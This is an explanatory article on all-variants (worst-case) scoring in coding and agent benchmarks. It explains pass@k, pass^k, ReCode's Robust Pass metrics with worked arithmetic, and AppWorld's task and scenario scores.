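# All-variants scoring in agent and code-generation benchmarks

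## What it means to pass every variant of a task

All-variants scoring is a strict way to grade AI systems on benchmarks that test coding or the use of software tools. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a check for success, and most benchmarks contain only one version of each task. All-variants scoring uses several equivalent versions, and a system earns credit for a task only if it succeeds on all of them.

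Suppose a benchmark has one task, which asks for a short Python function and comes in three wordings: "check whether all the numbers in a list are different", "return True unless some number in the list occurs twice", and "tell whether the list is free of repeated numbers". The same unit tests apply to all three. They run the function on known inputs and compare its output with the right answer, such as True for the list 1, 5, 7, 9 and False for 2, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9. If a model writes a correct function from the first two wordings and a faulty one from the third, its average score, the share of successes over all tasks and variants, is two thirds. Its all-variants score, the share of tasks on which it succeeds on every variant tested, is zero because it failed one variant of the only task.

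Real models fail in this way. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) paraphrased the description of an almost identical task by machine-translating it into another language and back. InCoder-6B, a code-writing model, wrote the right comparison for the original description but the opposite one for the paraphrase, so the second function returned True for exactly the lists that contain repeats.

### Variants and equivalence

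A variant is a version of a benchmark task that differs from the other versions in its wording, code or setting. Variants are semantically equivalent if they require the same result, so that the same check of success applies to all of them. The request itself can stay unchanged. In *A Jagged Frontier* (2026), a study from Colorado State University and Microsoft, an agent has to repair a fault in a software repository. The study varies the surrounding code by renaming identifiers, inserting code that has no effect, and restructuring the control flow. These changes preserve both the program's behavior and the repair task.

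A benchmark's makers have to establish that a task's variants are equivalent, since an automatic paraphrase can easily change the meaning of a request. Wang and colleagues showed 150 pairs of original and altered prompts to five annotators each, and in 90% of the pairs at least three of the five judged the meaning exactly preserved. The remaining pairs matter more under all-variants scoring than under averaging. If one of five variants has changed in meaning, a model that follows the changed wording will fail its tests and lose a fifth of the credit for the task under averaging, but all of it under all-variants scoring.

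The rule that a group counts only if every member is right is older than these benchmarks. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied it to groups of nearly identical test items, edited so that the correct answer would typically change. For example, a caption about two chow dogs is true of a pair of photographs, but the same caption about two cats is false. On the dataset containing this example, a strong model of the time got 76.4% of the original items right but only 30.1% of the complete sets. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) distinguishes such sets from groups of paraphrases, whose members share one answer. The difference reverses what a failure means, because a model that overlooks the edit fails a contrast set, but overlooking the edit is the desired behavior when the variants are equivalent.

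### Repeated attempts at an unchanged task

A system can also give different results on the same version of a task. Language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and a different early pick can lead to a different program. Several common measures of success over repeated attempts have confusingly similar names.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted pass@k from Kulal and colleagues and used it to test Codex, a model for writing Python. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% at least once in 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to having someone who already knows the tests pick the best of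 k samples. It suits work in which a programmer can run the tests and discard the failures.

For customer service, where an agent gets no second chance, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. It equals pass@1 when k = 1, but as k grows, pass^k falls while pass@k rises. GPT-4o, acting as a shop's service agent, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. When k is the number of runs per task, pass^k is the share of tasks solved in every run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this share as its direct measure of reliability, alongside the average success rate as a measure of capability.

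The strict count is low for current systems as well. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven leading models five times each on 100 coding tasks they had selected for difficulty. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs, so no model's pass^5 can exceed 20% by that standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 67.3%, but that average includes partial credit, so inconsistency can explain only part of the gap.

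Run-to-run variation is the difference in results between repeated attempts at the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real repositories. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times, and the best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Success on individual tasks varied more than these totals suggest. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the scaffold R2E-Gym, had a 34.4% average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% for at least one success in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% for success in all five (pass^5).

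Suppose a benchmark used five exact copies of each task as its variants. Apart from sampling error, the all-variants score would by definition equal pass^5, and DeepSWE-preview's score would fall from 34.4% to 15.5%. So with only one run per variant, a gap between the average score and the all-variants score doesn't prove that the variants hurt performance.

The two usual remedies for run-to-run variation are greedy decoding and repeated runs. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. This removes most of the variation when a model writes one short function, but it works less well for agents. Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation at temperature 0, which is meant to make the choice of tokens deterministic. In one pair of runs on the same repair job, the model produced the same first 93 tokens and then chose a different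 phrase, and only one of the runs ended in a working repair. *A Jagged Frontier* instead runs the agent several times on the original repository and several times on the rewritten ones, then compares the success rates.

Yao and colleagues' benchmark falls between repeating a task and varying it. A second language model plays the customer and words the same request differently from one trial to the next. The task's instructions stay fixed, so the measure is pass^k, but the score partly reflects the agent's sensitivity to wording.

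### The worst variant and the worst condition

The all-variants score is also called the worst-case score, and the two are equivalent for pass-or-fail results. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, a task's minimum result is 1 only when every variant passes. Averaging these minimums over tasks therefore gives the fraction of tasks on which every variant passed. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, defines its measures over repeated trials in the same way, using the minimum for pass^k and the maximum for pass@k.

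When marks are graded, the lowest mark doesn't by itself determine whether a task passes. Marks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have a minimum of 0.4, which is neither a pass nor a fail until someone sets a threshold. *Claw-Eval* sets it at 0.75, so this task fails. Another option is to average the minima without setting a threshold. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) does this for general requests to chatbots, using the original wording of each request and ten paraphrases. Llama-2-70B-chat, by now an old model, had an average mark of 29.2 out of 100, but averaged 9.4 on the worst wording of each request.

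"Worst case" has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with this one. Instead of looking for the worst variant of each task, one can score the whole benchmark under each wording and report the lowest of those scores. In symbols, let r_ij be the result on task i under variant j, with N tasks:

$$\text{all-variants score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{j} r_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{worst-condition score}=\min_{j}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_{ij}$$

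The order of the two operations matters, as a benchmark with two tasks and two wordings is enough to show.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | pass | fail | fail |
| Task 2 | fail | pass | fail |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Wording decides the outcome of both tasks, but the totals don't show this because each wording scores 50%. The worst-condition score is therefore also 50%. The all-variants score can never be higher than the worst-condition score, because a task that passes under every wording also passes under the lowest-scoring one. The worst-condition score can never be higher than the average.

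In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measure accuracy by condition. They ask small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) the same questions under several prompt templates, and report the accuracy gap between the best and worst templates. On a sentiment classification test, the gap was 8.4 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 50.0 points for Mistral-7B. The gap is useful to a developer who has to choose one template for everything. But individual answers can change even when the gap is small, or zero, as in the two-task example.

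Cao and colleagues object to studies of this design on similar grounds, because the best instruction may differ from case to case. Viewing results by condition also requires conditions that apply across the whole benchmark, such as a template or a fixed way of rewriting code. If each task has its own freely written paraphrases, the third paraphrase of one task is unrelated to the third paraphrase of another, so the "worst condition" would depend on arbitrary numbering. The worst variant of each task is well defined in both cases.

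### Two agents with the same score

Later comparisons use a larger example, a benchmark of 100 tasks with five equivalent variants each. For simplicity, results do not vary from run to run.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with all five variants passed | 60 | 60 |
| Tasks with four of five passed | 25 | 0 |
| Tasks with none passed | 15 | 40 |
| Average score | 80% | 60% |
| All-variants score | 60% | 60% |

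Agent 1 passes 300 variants on its 60 secure tasks and another 100 on the 25 uncertain ones, for a total of 400 out of 500. Agent 2 passes 300. Both have the same all-variants score, because a task with four passes out of five counts the same as a task with none. Agent 1's worst-condition score depends on which variants fail, which the table doesn't show. If the same variant fails in all 25 uncertain tasks, the score under that variant is 60%; if the failures are spread evenly across the five variants, the score is 80% under each.

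Someone who words a request only one way never encounters the other four variants, and may seem to have no reason to care about them. If their wording is equally likely to be any of the five, the average score is their chance of success on a task picked at random, and Agent 1 is clearly the better choice, at 80% against 60%.

The all-variants score matters because users do not know beforehand whether their wording is the one that fails. Cao and colleagues looked for ways to spot the worst paraphrase in advance and found none that worked. Different models did badly on different paraphrases, and neither a model's internal states nor the probability it assigned to the text predicted the worst one well. With either agent, a user can count on success with any of these five wordings on 60% of tasks. Rephrasing after a failure is pointless with Agent 2, but with Agent 1 a second wording works on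 any of the 25 uncertain tasks, provided that the user notices that the first attempt went wrong.

A company that serves many people has more reason to look at the stricter number, because its customers will collectively use all the wordings. Yao and colleagues want a service agent to behave consistently when different kinds of users make the same request, and Wang and colleagues make much the same point about programmers, who describe the same function in very different ways. If customers are spread evenly over the five wordings, Agent 1 will fail one customer in five on each of its 25 uncertain tasks, and the other four will report that the task works.

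## ReCode and the Robust Pass metric

Wang and colleagues released ReCode in December 2022 and describe it as the first benchmark for the robustness of code generation. Most earlier work on robustness dealt with classification, where it is easy to see whether a small edit has flipped a label. Free text is harder to grade because two different answers can both be right. Code avoids this problem because it can be run against unit tests, and any function that passes counts as correct.

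ReCode's prompts come from two older collections of short Python problems. HumanEval consists of the 164 problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. Each has the first line of a function, a docstring (the plain-English description below that line) and an average of 7.7 unit tests. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of GitHub, which contains solutions to many published exercises. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) has 974 similar problems. In both collections, the model reads the prompt and writes the rest of the function.

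### The four kinds of change

Ten of ReCode's transformations alter the docstring. They include typos, random capitals, stray spaces, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into German and back. For example, one MBPP problem includes the phrase "all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string". The typo version changes "at least" to "ar leasy". Translation into German and back produces "all words in a string at least 4 characters long", and synonym substitution produces words that "equal at least 4 character long in a chain".

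Six transformations change the function's name everywhere it appears in the prompt. For example, `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` or `discover_char_long`. Changing only the naming style can make a model fail. Salesforce's 16-billion-parameter model CodeGen-16B-mono wrote code that correctly deleted the lowercase letters from a string when the function was named `remove_lowercase`. When the name was changed to `removeLowercase`, with the same description and examples, the model's code converted the whole string to lowercase.

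The other two categories need code to work on, so Wang and colleagues added the first half of the reference solution to each prompt. Six syntax transformations then rewrite this half without changing what it does. One turns a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop, and another reverses a comparison, so that `a<b` becomes `b>a`. Three rename the most frequent variable, each by a different method. The last inserts dead code, either a loop that runs zero times or a block under a condition that is never true. The six format transformations change only the layout. One exchanges tabs and spaces, one splits the longest line, one turns the docstring into comments, and three add empty lines, each in a different place. This makes 28 transformations in all, although the figure in the paper's abstract is more than 30.

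Each model has two baselines, one without the half-written solution and one with it. CodeGen-16B-mono solves 50 of the 164 HumanEval problems (0.305) from the description alone, which is the baseline for docstring and function-name changes. It solves 90 (0.549) when it also has half of the solution, which is the baseline for syntax and format changes.

Equivalent prompts can require different completions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CodeFort* that if a transformation renames the variable `i` to `b`, a correct completion must also use `b`, so the original reference solution would no longer work. The same unit tests still apply, because they check only what the finished function returns.

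Wang and colleagues chose the changes at random instead of searching for the prompt that a particular model handles worst. They argued that such adversarial attacks take more computation and often produce unnatural text. "Worst case" in ReCode therefore means the worst of a limited number of random versions, and a deliberate search could find worse ones.

### From several prompts to one score

For each problem and each transformation, ReCode creates s versions of the prompt. The model completes every version and gets credit for the problem only if all s completions pass the unit tests. Under greedy decoding there is one completion per version, so Robust Pass is the all-variants score. The original prompt is not among the s versions, so Robust Pass can be, and occasionally is, higher than the score on the original prompts.

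The definition takes more explaining when a model samples several completions for each prompt. It builds on the formula that Chen and colleagues use for pass@k. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

where the average runs over the problems x. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. A tempting shortcut is to take c/n as the chance of success and compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, but Chen and colleagues show that this is biased. Take a problem with a true success probability of 0.5 and suppose that n and k are both 2. The true pass@2 is 0.75, while the shortcut gives 0.625 on average.

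Robust Pass keeps the formula and replaces the single attempt with a row of attempts. Let x₁ to x_s be the versions of the prompt, and let f_i(x_j) be the i-th completion for version j. The i-th completions for all s versions form one row. A row counts as a success only if every completion in it passes. If R_x of the n rows for problem x succeed and there are N problems, then

$$RP_s@k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(1-\binom{n-R_x}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right)$$

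In lecture slides on the benchmark, Wang and colleagues describe this as the probability that at least one of k generations, picked at random from the n, is "robustly correct". The made-up example below has two versions of one problem and four completions for each version.

| Row | Version 1 | Version 2 | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | fail | fail |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | fail | pass | fail |
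| 4 | fail | fail | fail |

Half of the completions for each version pass, but row 2 is the only one of the four rows in which every completion passes, so RP₂@1 is 0.25. For k = 2, three of the six possible pairs of rows include row 2, so RP₂@2 is 0.5.

Giving each version its own k tries would produce a different number. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of success on each of two versions, independently on every attempt, and k = 2. A row succeeds with probability 0.25, so the chance that at least one of two rows succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.25)² = 0.44. With separate tries, each version has a 0.75 chance of at least one success, and both succeed with probability 0.75² = 0.56. The difference comes from cases in which the first attempt works only for one version and the second only for the other, so both versions have a working program but neither row succeeds.

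In general, if p_j is the chance of success on version j and all attempts are independent, the two quantities for a single problem are

$$\text{rows: } 1-\Bigl(1-\prod_{j}p_j\Bigr)^{k}\qquad\qquad\text{separate tries: }\prod_{j}\bigl(1-(1-p_j)^{k}\bigr)$$

The two agree when k = 1. For larger k the first can never exceed the second, since one complete row already contains a success for every version. The gap becomes very wide when there are many versions. For five versions with a success probability of 0.5 each and k = 10, rows give 0.27 and separate tries give 0.995. If five programmers each used one of the wordings, generated ten completions and kept one that passed the tests, all five would almost certainly end up with a working function. The 0.27 is the probability that all five succeed on the same attempt number at least once, which none of them would notice.

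The pairing of attempts into rows is also arbitrary. The same eight programs would give an RP₂@2 of 0.83 if the two passes in the table's second column were in rows 1 and 2, making two complete rows, and 0 if they were in rows 3 and 4, making none. This noise shrinks with a larger n and averages out over many problems, but it makes Robust Pass hard to interpret for a single problem.

None of this affects the main results, because Wang and colleagues obtained them with greedy decoding, which leaves only one row per problem.

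### Robust Drop and Robust Relative

Robust Pass is low for a weak model whether or not the changes had any effect. Wang and colleagues therefore also report Robust Drop, the loss as a share of the original score:

$$RD_s@k=\frac{\text{pass@}k-RP_s@k}{\text{pass@}k}$$

A fall from 50 solved problems to 21 is a Robust Drop of 58%.

Neither number accounts for problems that the model fails in their original form but solves in a changed one, whereas Robust Relative does. Under greedy decoding, it is the share of problems whose result changes in either direction. A problem counts as a loss if the original passes and at least one version fails, and as a gain if the original fails and at least one version passes. For example, CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 HumanEval problems both before and after the docstrings were changed to the past tense, so its Robust Drop was zero. Its Robust Relative was 7.3%,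 or 12 problems, which means that it lost six problems and gained six others.

The same arithmetic can be used to compare the effects of rewording and code changes. Across all docstring changes, the model went from solving 50 problems to solving 21, while 58 problems changed in one direction or the other. That implies at least 29 losses and at most 29 gains, with equal numbers unless the model solved every version of some problem that it had failed in the original. If such cases were rare, rewording helped at least once on nearly as many problems as it hurt. Syntax changes hurt more often than they helped, with at least 64 losses and at most 13 gains.

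Robust Relative is a poor basis for ranking models, though, because a model that solves few problems has few correct solutions to lose when the prompts change. GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, has the lowest value of all nine models for docstring changes on HumanEval, at 11.0%, but it solves only 20 of the 164 original problems. A model that failed every prompt would score zero, the best possible value. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three metrics.

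Later papers use ReCode's three measures differently. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) ranks models by Robust Pass and uses the other two measures only to separate near-ties. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) keeps the relative drop but computes it from ordinary pass@1 on the changed prompts. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) supplements Robust Pass with partial credit.

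### Results for the models of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested six CodeGen models, two InCoder models from Meta, and GPT-J from EleutherAI. All date from 2021 or 2022 and are far weaker than current systems, so the results are now mainly useful for showing how the metric behaves. The table shows results for CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest of the nine, on HumanEval with greedy decoding and s = 5. Each entry is the number of problems solved out of 164.

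| Category | Original prompts | Mildest single transformation | Harshest single transformation | All transformations in the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 50 | 51 (future tense) | 29 (random capitals; stray spaces) | 21 |
| Function name | 50 | 50 (inflected words; synonyms) | 42 (random capitals) | 35 |
| Code syntax | 90 | 88 (`for` and `while`) | 26 (dead code) | 26 |
| Code format | 90 | 92 (tabs) | 75 (comments; random empty lines) | 58 |

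The model's pass rate falls from 0.305 to 0.128 with docstring changes and from 0.549 to 0.159 with syntax changes. On MBPP, the docstring drop is similar, from 0.407 to 0.163, but the syntax drop is much larger, from 0.571 (556 problems) to 0.038 (37 problems).

Larger models did better on Robust Pass. Wang and colleagues report averages across all categories of 0.174 for the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen-mono and 0.217 for the 16-billion-parameter version. Robust Relative also rose with size, from 27.9% to 35.9%, and they suggest that larger models may be overfitting. This inference is weak, since the larger model also solves more of the original prompts and so has more results that can change from correct to incorrect.

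CodeGen models had the best Robust Pass among models of the same size, but Wang and colleagues also claim that they lost a larger share of their original performance. The HumanEval figures for function names fit this claim, with a Robust Drop of 44% for CodeGen-6B-mono, 36% for InCoder-6B and 40% for GPT-J. On MBPP, however, CodeGen-6B-mono has the smallest drop of the three in every category, including 30% for function names, against 56% and 68% for the other two.

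### How many versions s = 5 means

These scores are much stricter than scores over five variants would be. To get credit for a problem in the docstring category, a model has to solve all 38 versions of it, which come from ten docstring transformations. Seven of the transformations are random and yield five versions each. The other three, back-translation and the two changes of tense, are deterministic and yield one version each.

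Counted the same way, function names have 26 versions, from five random transformations and one fixed one. Format changes have one random transformation and five fixed ones, giving 10 versions. Syntax has 22 or 26, depending on how many times the procedure runs a renaming method that gets new names from another language model, CodeBERT. These totals are upper limits on the number of distinct prompts. The typo transformation, for example, alters each character with a probability of only 0.05, so it often leaves a short function name unchanged.

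A category score can therefore never be higher than the lowest score for a single transformation in it, and it is usually lower because different transformations break different problems. CodeGen-16B-mono solves 29 problems under random capitals in the docstring and 29 under stray spaces, but only 21 under every transformation. The effect is clearest for format changes, where at least 75 of the 90 problems remain solved under any single change but only 58 remain solved under all six.

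This also means that scores for the four categories are not directly comparable. This model's Robust Drop is smaller for format changes (36%) than for docstring changes (58%), but the format score comes from 10 versions and the docstring score from 38.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to syntax changes, which they see as a serious limitation in how models understand syntax. The scores for single transformations suggest that most of this sensitivity is to one change, the insertion of dead code. CodeGen-16B-mono solves 26 HumanEval problems under dead code alone and 26 under all six syntax transformations, so adding the other five does not lower its score. The two numbers are equal for six of the nine models. The other five transformations are mild individually. The harshest replaces a variable's name with a random string of letters and digits, and still leaves 77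 of the 90 problems solved. On MBPP, dead code alone brings the model from 556 problems down to 54, and the other five transformations remove only 17 more.

One of the failures that Wang and colleagues reproduce suggests why dead code does so much damage. The half-written function, which converts a number to another base, breaks off just inside a `while` loop. The transformation inserts a second loop there that never runs and contains `return ret`. The model should have written the body of the original `while` loop, but it produced an empty line and stopped, perhaps because a `return` normally comes at the end of a function. Wang and colleagues observe that dead code is especially misleading when the completion has to start right after it. A short, half-finished function has few places for an insertion, so there is a good chance that at least one of five random draws lands at the end, and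 under the all-variants rule a failure on that one version counts as a failure on the whole problem.

Position seems to matter for some format changes too. In another example, the prompt stops partway through a three-way condition, and adding a single empty line at the end made CodeGen-16B-mono leave out the last branch.

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote ReCode, later trained CodeGen models on changed code and cut their Robust Drop under syntax changes from 95% to 55%. They avoided teaching the models to write dead code, which they class with typos as an unnatural addition to a prompt. That classification is hard to reconcile with ReCode's aim of using only changes that occur in practice.

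### The choice of s

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of s on CodeGen-16B-mono by raising it from 1 to 10 under greedy decoding. Robust Drop and Robust Relative both increased with s and then began to level off. An increase is expected because adding versions to an existing set can only remove problems from the list of full successes, but how fast the drop grows has to be measured. The effect was largest for docstring and syntax changes, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the larger number of possible versions. That explanation fits the version counts, since going from s = 5 to s = 10 adds 35 docstring versions but only five format versions.

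They recommend s = 5 as a compromise between computation and severity. The number of completions grows in proportion to s. At s = 5, the four categories together give about 100 versions of each problem, so testing one model on the 1,138 problems in the two collections already takes about 110,000 completions. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless chose s = 10. Most of the versions are random, so two teams that generate their own would test models on different prompts. Wang and colleagues have released a fixed set of changed prompts for later comparisons.

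Wang and colleagues also ran CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval with one version per transformation, which gives a rough idea of how much of the fall occurs at s = 1. They sampled 100 completions per prompt, at a low temperature so that the samples varied little. The docstring category had ten versions of each problem, and its score fell from 0.306 to 0.143. That is a Robust Drop of 53%, compared with 58% for 38 versions under greedy decoding, so most of the loss appears with the first version of each transformation. The additional versions mattered more for syntax changes, where the drop was 55% at s = 1 and 71% at s = 5.

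In this experiment's function-name results, six versions with sampling produced a drop of 40%, while 26 versions under greedy decoding produced a drop of only 30%. Fewer versions cannot make the rule stricter, so the larger drop probably comes from run-to-run variation. In the sampled experiment, a row succeeds only if six separate random completions all pass, and some rows will fail for reasons unrelated to the function's name. The difference is about five problems out of 164, so it is suggestive at best.

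The number of completions had little effect on the averages. The docstring score was 0.128 with 1 sample, 0.140 with 10 and 0.143 with 100. Wang and colleagues also increased k, again with s = 1 and 100 samples. Robust Drop stayed about the same because pass@k and Robust Pass rose together. Robust Relative increased because more results can change when more samples are selected.

### Human ratings of the changed prompts

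All these scores assume that the versions are fair. To check this, Wang and colleagues had software engineers with Python experience rate 150 pairs for preserved meaning. A rating of 0 meant the meaning had changed completely, 0.5 meant it had changed slightly, and 1 meant it matched exactly. The average was 0.92 for both HumanEval and MBPP.

Raters separately scored how natural the prompts looked, with 0 for not natural, 0.5 for possible but rare in practice, and 1 for natural. The original prompts averaged 0.92, while the changed ones averaged 0.75 for HumanEval and 0.80 for MBPP. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to typos and random capitals. Among the single changes to docstrings and function names in the table above, random capitals also do the most damage or tie for the most, so part of the measured fragility comes from prompts that the raters found unusual.

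The raters did not always agree. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for unanimity, was 0.52 for meaning and 0.36 for the naturalness of changed prompts. Wang and colleagues call this moderate agreement and say that people have different tastes in code.

ReCode also reports automatic checks, which it describes as less reliable than the human ones. According to a language model that measures sentence similarity, changed docstrings had an average similarity of 0.93 to the originals, and changed function names 0.81. The lower figure reflects the measure's limits more than the changes to the names. For example, changing `intersperse` to `intErspErse` lowered the similarity to 0.21, although any programmer would recognize the word. For syntax and format changes, a measure of code similarity averaged about 0.96.

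The human ratings are better evidence for the benchmark as a whole than for individual transformations. The sample of 150 pairs covers 28 transformations, or about five pairs each, which is too few to show whether, for example, synonym substitution preserves meaning as reliably as a change of tense. Raters also judged one changed prompt at a time, whereas a docstring score depends on as many as 38 changed prompts.

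## AppWorld and credit for whole scenarios

ReCode's versions of a problem all ask for the same function, but AppWorld, an agent benchmark that Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, applies the all-or-nothing rule to tasks that only resemble one another. The agent runs errands for a fictional user in a simulation of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. It operates the apps through their APIs, the commands that programs use to control them. The original AppWorld has 457 APIs and about 100 simulated people, according to *ProST* (2025).

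AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three and has two scores. Task Goal Completion, or the "task score", is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every test. Scenario Goal Completion, or the "scenario score", is the share of scenarios in which it passes every test on all three tasks. The task score corresponds to the average score, and the scenario score corresponds to the all-variants score.

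*ProST* counts 750 tasks in 250 scenarios, while *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) counts 244 scenarios. The difference seems to lie in the training and development sets. *ProST* lists 105 training tasks and 60 development tasks, while *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 90 and 57, which is six scenarios fewer. Both papers list 168 tasks (56 scenarios) in the normal test set and 417 tasks (139 scenarios) in the challenge test set, which includes apps that do not occur in training.

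### One scenario and its tests

Each scenario is a template with blanks. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Buy me {color} shirt in {size} size on Amazon". A program turns the template into tasks. Its setup part chooses the user, fills in the blanks and edits a copy of the shared database to suit the task. Its evaluation part compares the database before and after the agent's work to check that all the expected changes happened and no others did, so the agent can take any route to the result. The third part is a working solution, which shows that the task is solvable as set.

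The following three tasks are invented but follow this design. Suppose an agent searches for shirts, reads the first page of results, puts the first match in the user's cart, and orders everything in the cart.

| Task | Starting state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red shirt, medium | Match on the first page; cart empty | Pass |
| Blue shirt, large | Match on the third page; cart empty | Fail: the agent finds no shirt |
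| Green shirt, small | Match on the first page; a toaster already in the cart | Fail: the agent also buys the toaster |

On the third task, the agent buys the right shirt in the right color and size. It still fails because the toaster counts as an unexpected change to the database. The agent earns a third of the credit for tasks and none for the scenario. A benchmark with only the first task would have given it full marks.

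An agent could pass one of these tasks by luck. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe a task to buy a coffee grinder that fits on a 6.3-by-6.3-inch countertop and has a seller rating of at least 4.5. Their basic agent did not enforce the size limit and failed. It would have passed with the same mistake if the first well-rated grinder had happened to be small enough. An agent is less likely to get credit through this kind of luck when it must pass all three tasks, each with different details.

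### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The earliest results come from GPT-4o and other models of its generation, and Princeton's HAL leaderboard still lists them on its *AppWorld Normal* and *AppWorld Challenge* pages. The best agent was GPT-4o in a ReAct scaffold, where the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Here it acts by writing short pieces of code.

Three newer sources give both scores. In *SkillForge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning and kept revising a library of written strategies during the training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite the best entry on the official leaderboard, a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B that Alibaba Cloud submitted in February 2026 without a paper. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on original AppWorld tasks as a baseline for their new tasks. Their percentages match 87 of 102 tasks and 24 of 34 scenarios, so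 the baseline apparently covers only the 34 challenge scenarios from which they built the new tasks.

The table also gives the cube of the task score. If an agent had the same chance *p* of solving every task, independently of the others, it would complete *p*³ of the scenarios.

| Agent | Test set | Task score | Task score cubed | Scenario score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ReAct | Normal | 48.8% | 11.6% | 32.1% |
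| GPT-4o, ReAct | Challenge | 30.2% | 2.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, SkillForge | Normal | 44.6% | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, SkillForge | Normal | 59.5% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, Alibaba Cloud | Normal | 86.9% | 65.6% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, Alibaba Cloud | Challenge | 67.6% | 30.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.5, code-writing agent | 34 challenge scenarios | 85.3% | 62.1% | 70.6% |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page, which uses the leaderboard's task-by-task records, supports the figures for Qwen3-14B. It gives a success rate of 73.16%, which matches 146 normal and 282 challenge tasks solved out of 585 in total.

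Some newer models have higher task scores but no usable scenario score. GPT-5.4 reached task scores of 88.7% on the normal set and 85.4% on the challenge set with the method in *Not All Skills Help*. That paper expands SGC as "Sub-Goal Completion" and reports SGC values higher than the task scores for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scenario score cannot be higher than the task score when every scenario has three tasks, so those values must measure something else.

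### Why scenario scores are higher than the cube

Every scenario score in the table is above the cube of the task score, and most are far above it. This means that an agent that solves one task in a scenario is more likely than usual to solve the other two. In the extreme case, an agent that solves every task in half of the scenarios and none in the other half has a task score and a scenario score of 50%, while the cube of its task score is 12.5%.

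Differences in difficulty between scenarios are enough to produce the excess, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent has mastered whole templates. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance on each task in half of the scenarios and a 0.1 chance on each task in the rest, with all results independent. Its task score is 50% and its scenario score is about 36.5%. AppWorld's scenarios do vary a great deal. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* looked at the first task of each of 206 scenarios and found that these tasks took between 7 and 649 API calls, with a median of 27.

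Counting failures shows the clustering more directly. Alibaba Cloud's entry failed 22 of the 168 normal tasks. Those failures could have fallen in anywhere from 8 to 22 scenarios, which would put the scenario score between 60.7% and 85.7%. They fell in 11, an average of two per failed scenario. GPT-5.5 failed 15 tasks in 10 scenarios, so its failures were more spread out. That is why its scenario score is almost ten points lower although its task score is nearly the same. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and ten points is only about three of GPT-5.5's 34 scenarios.

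The two scores can also rank agents in opposite orders. Among the early normal-set results, one GPT-4o agent solved 75 tasks and completed 13 scenarios, while another solved 57 tasks but completed 15 scenarios. Of two other entries on the challenge set, one solved 82 tasks and completed 11 scenarios, and the other solved 80 tasks and completed 17 scenarios. Each of these results comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be run-to-run variation.

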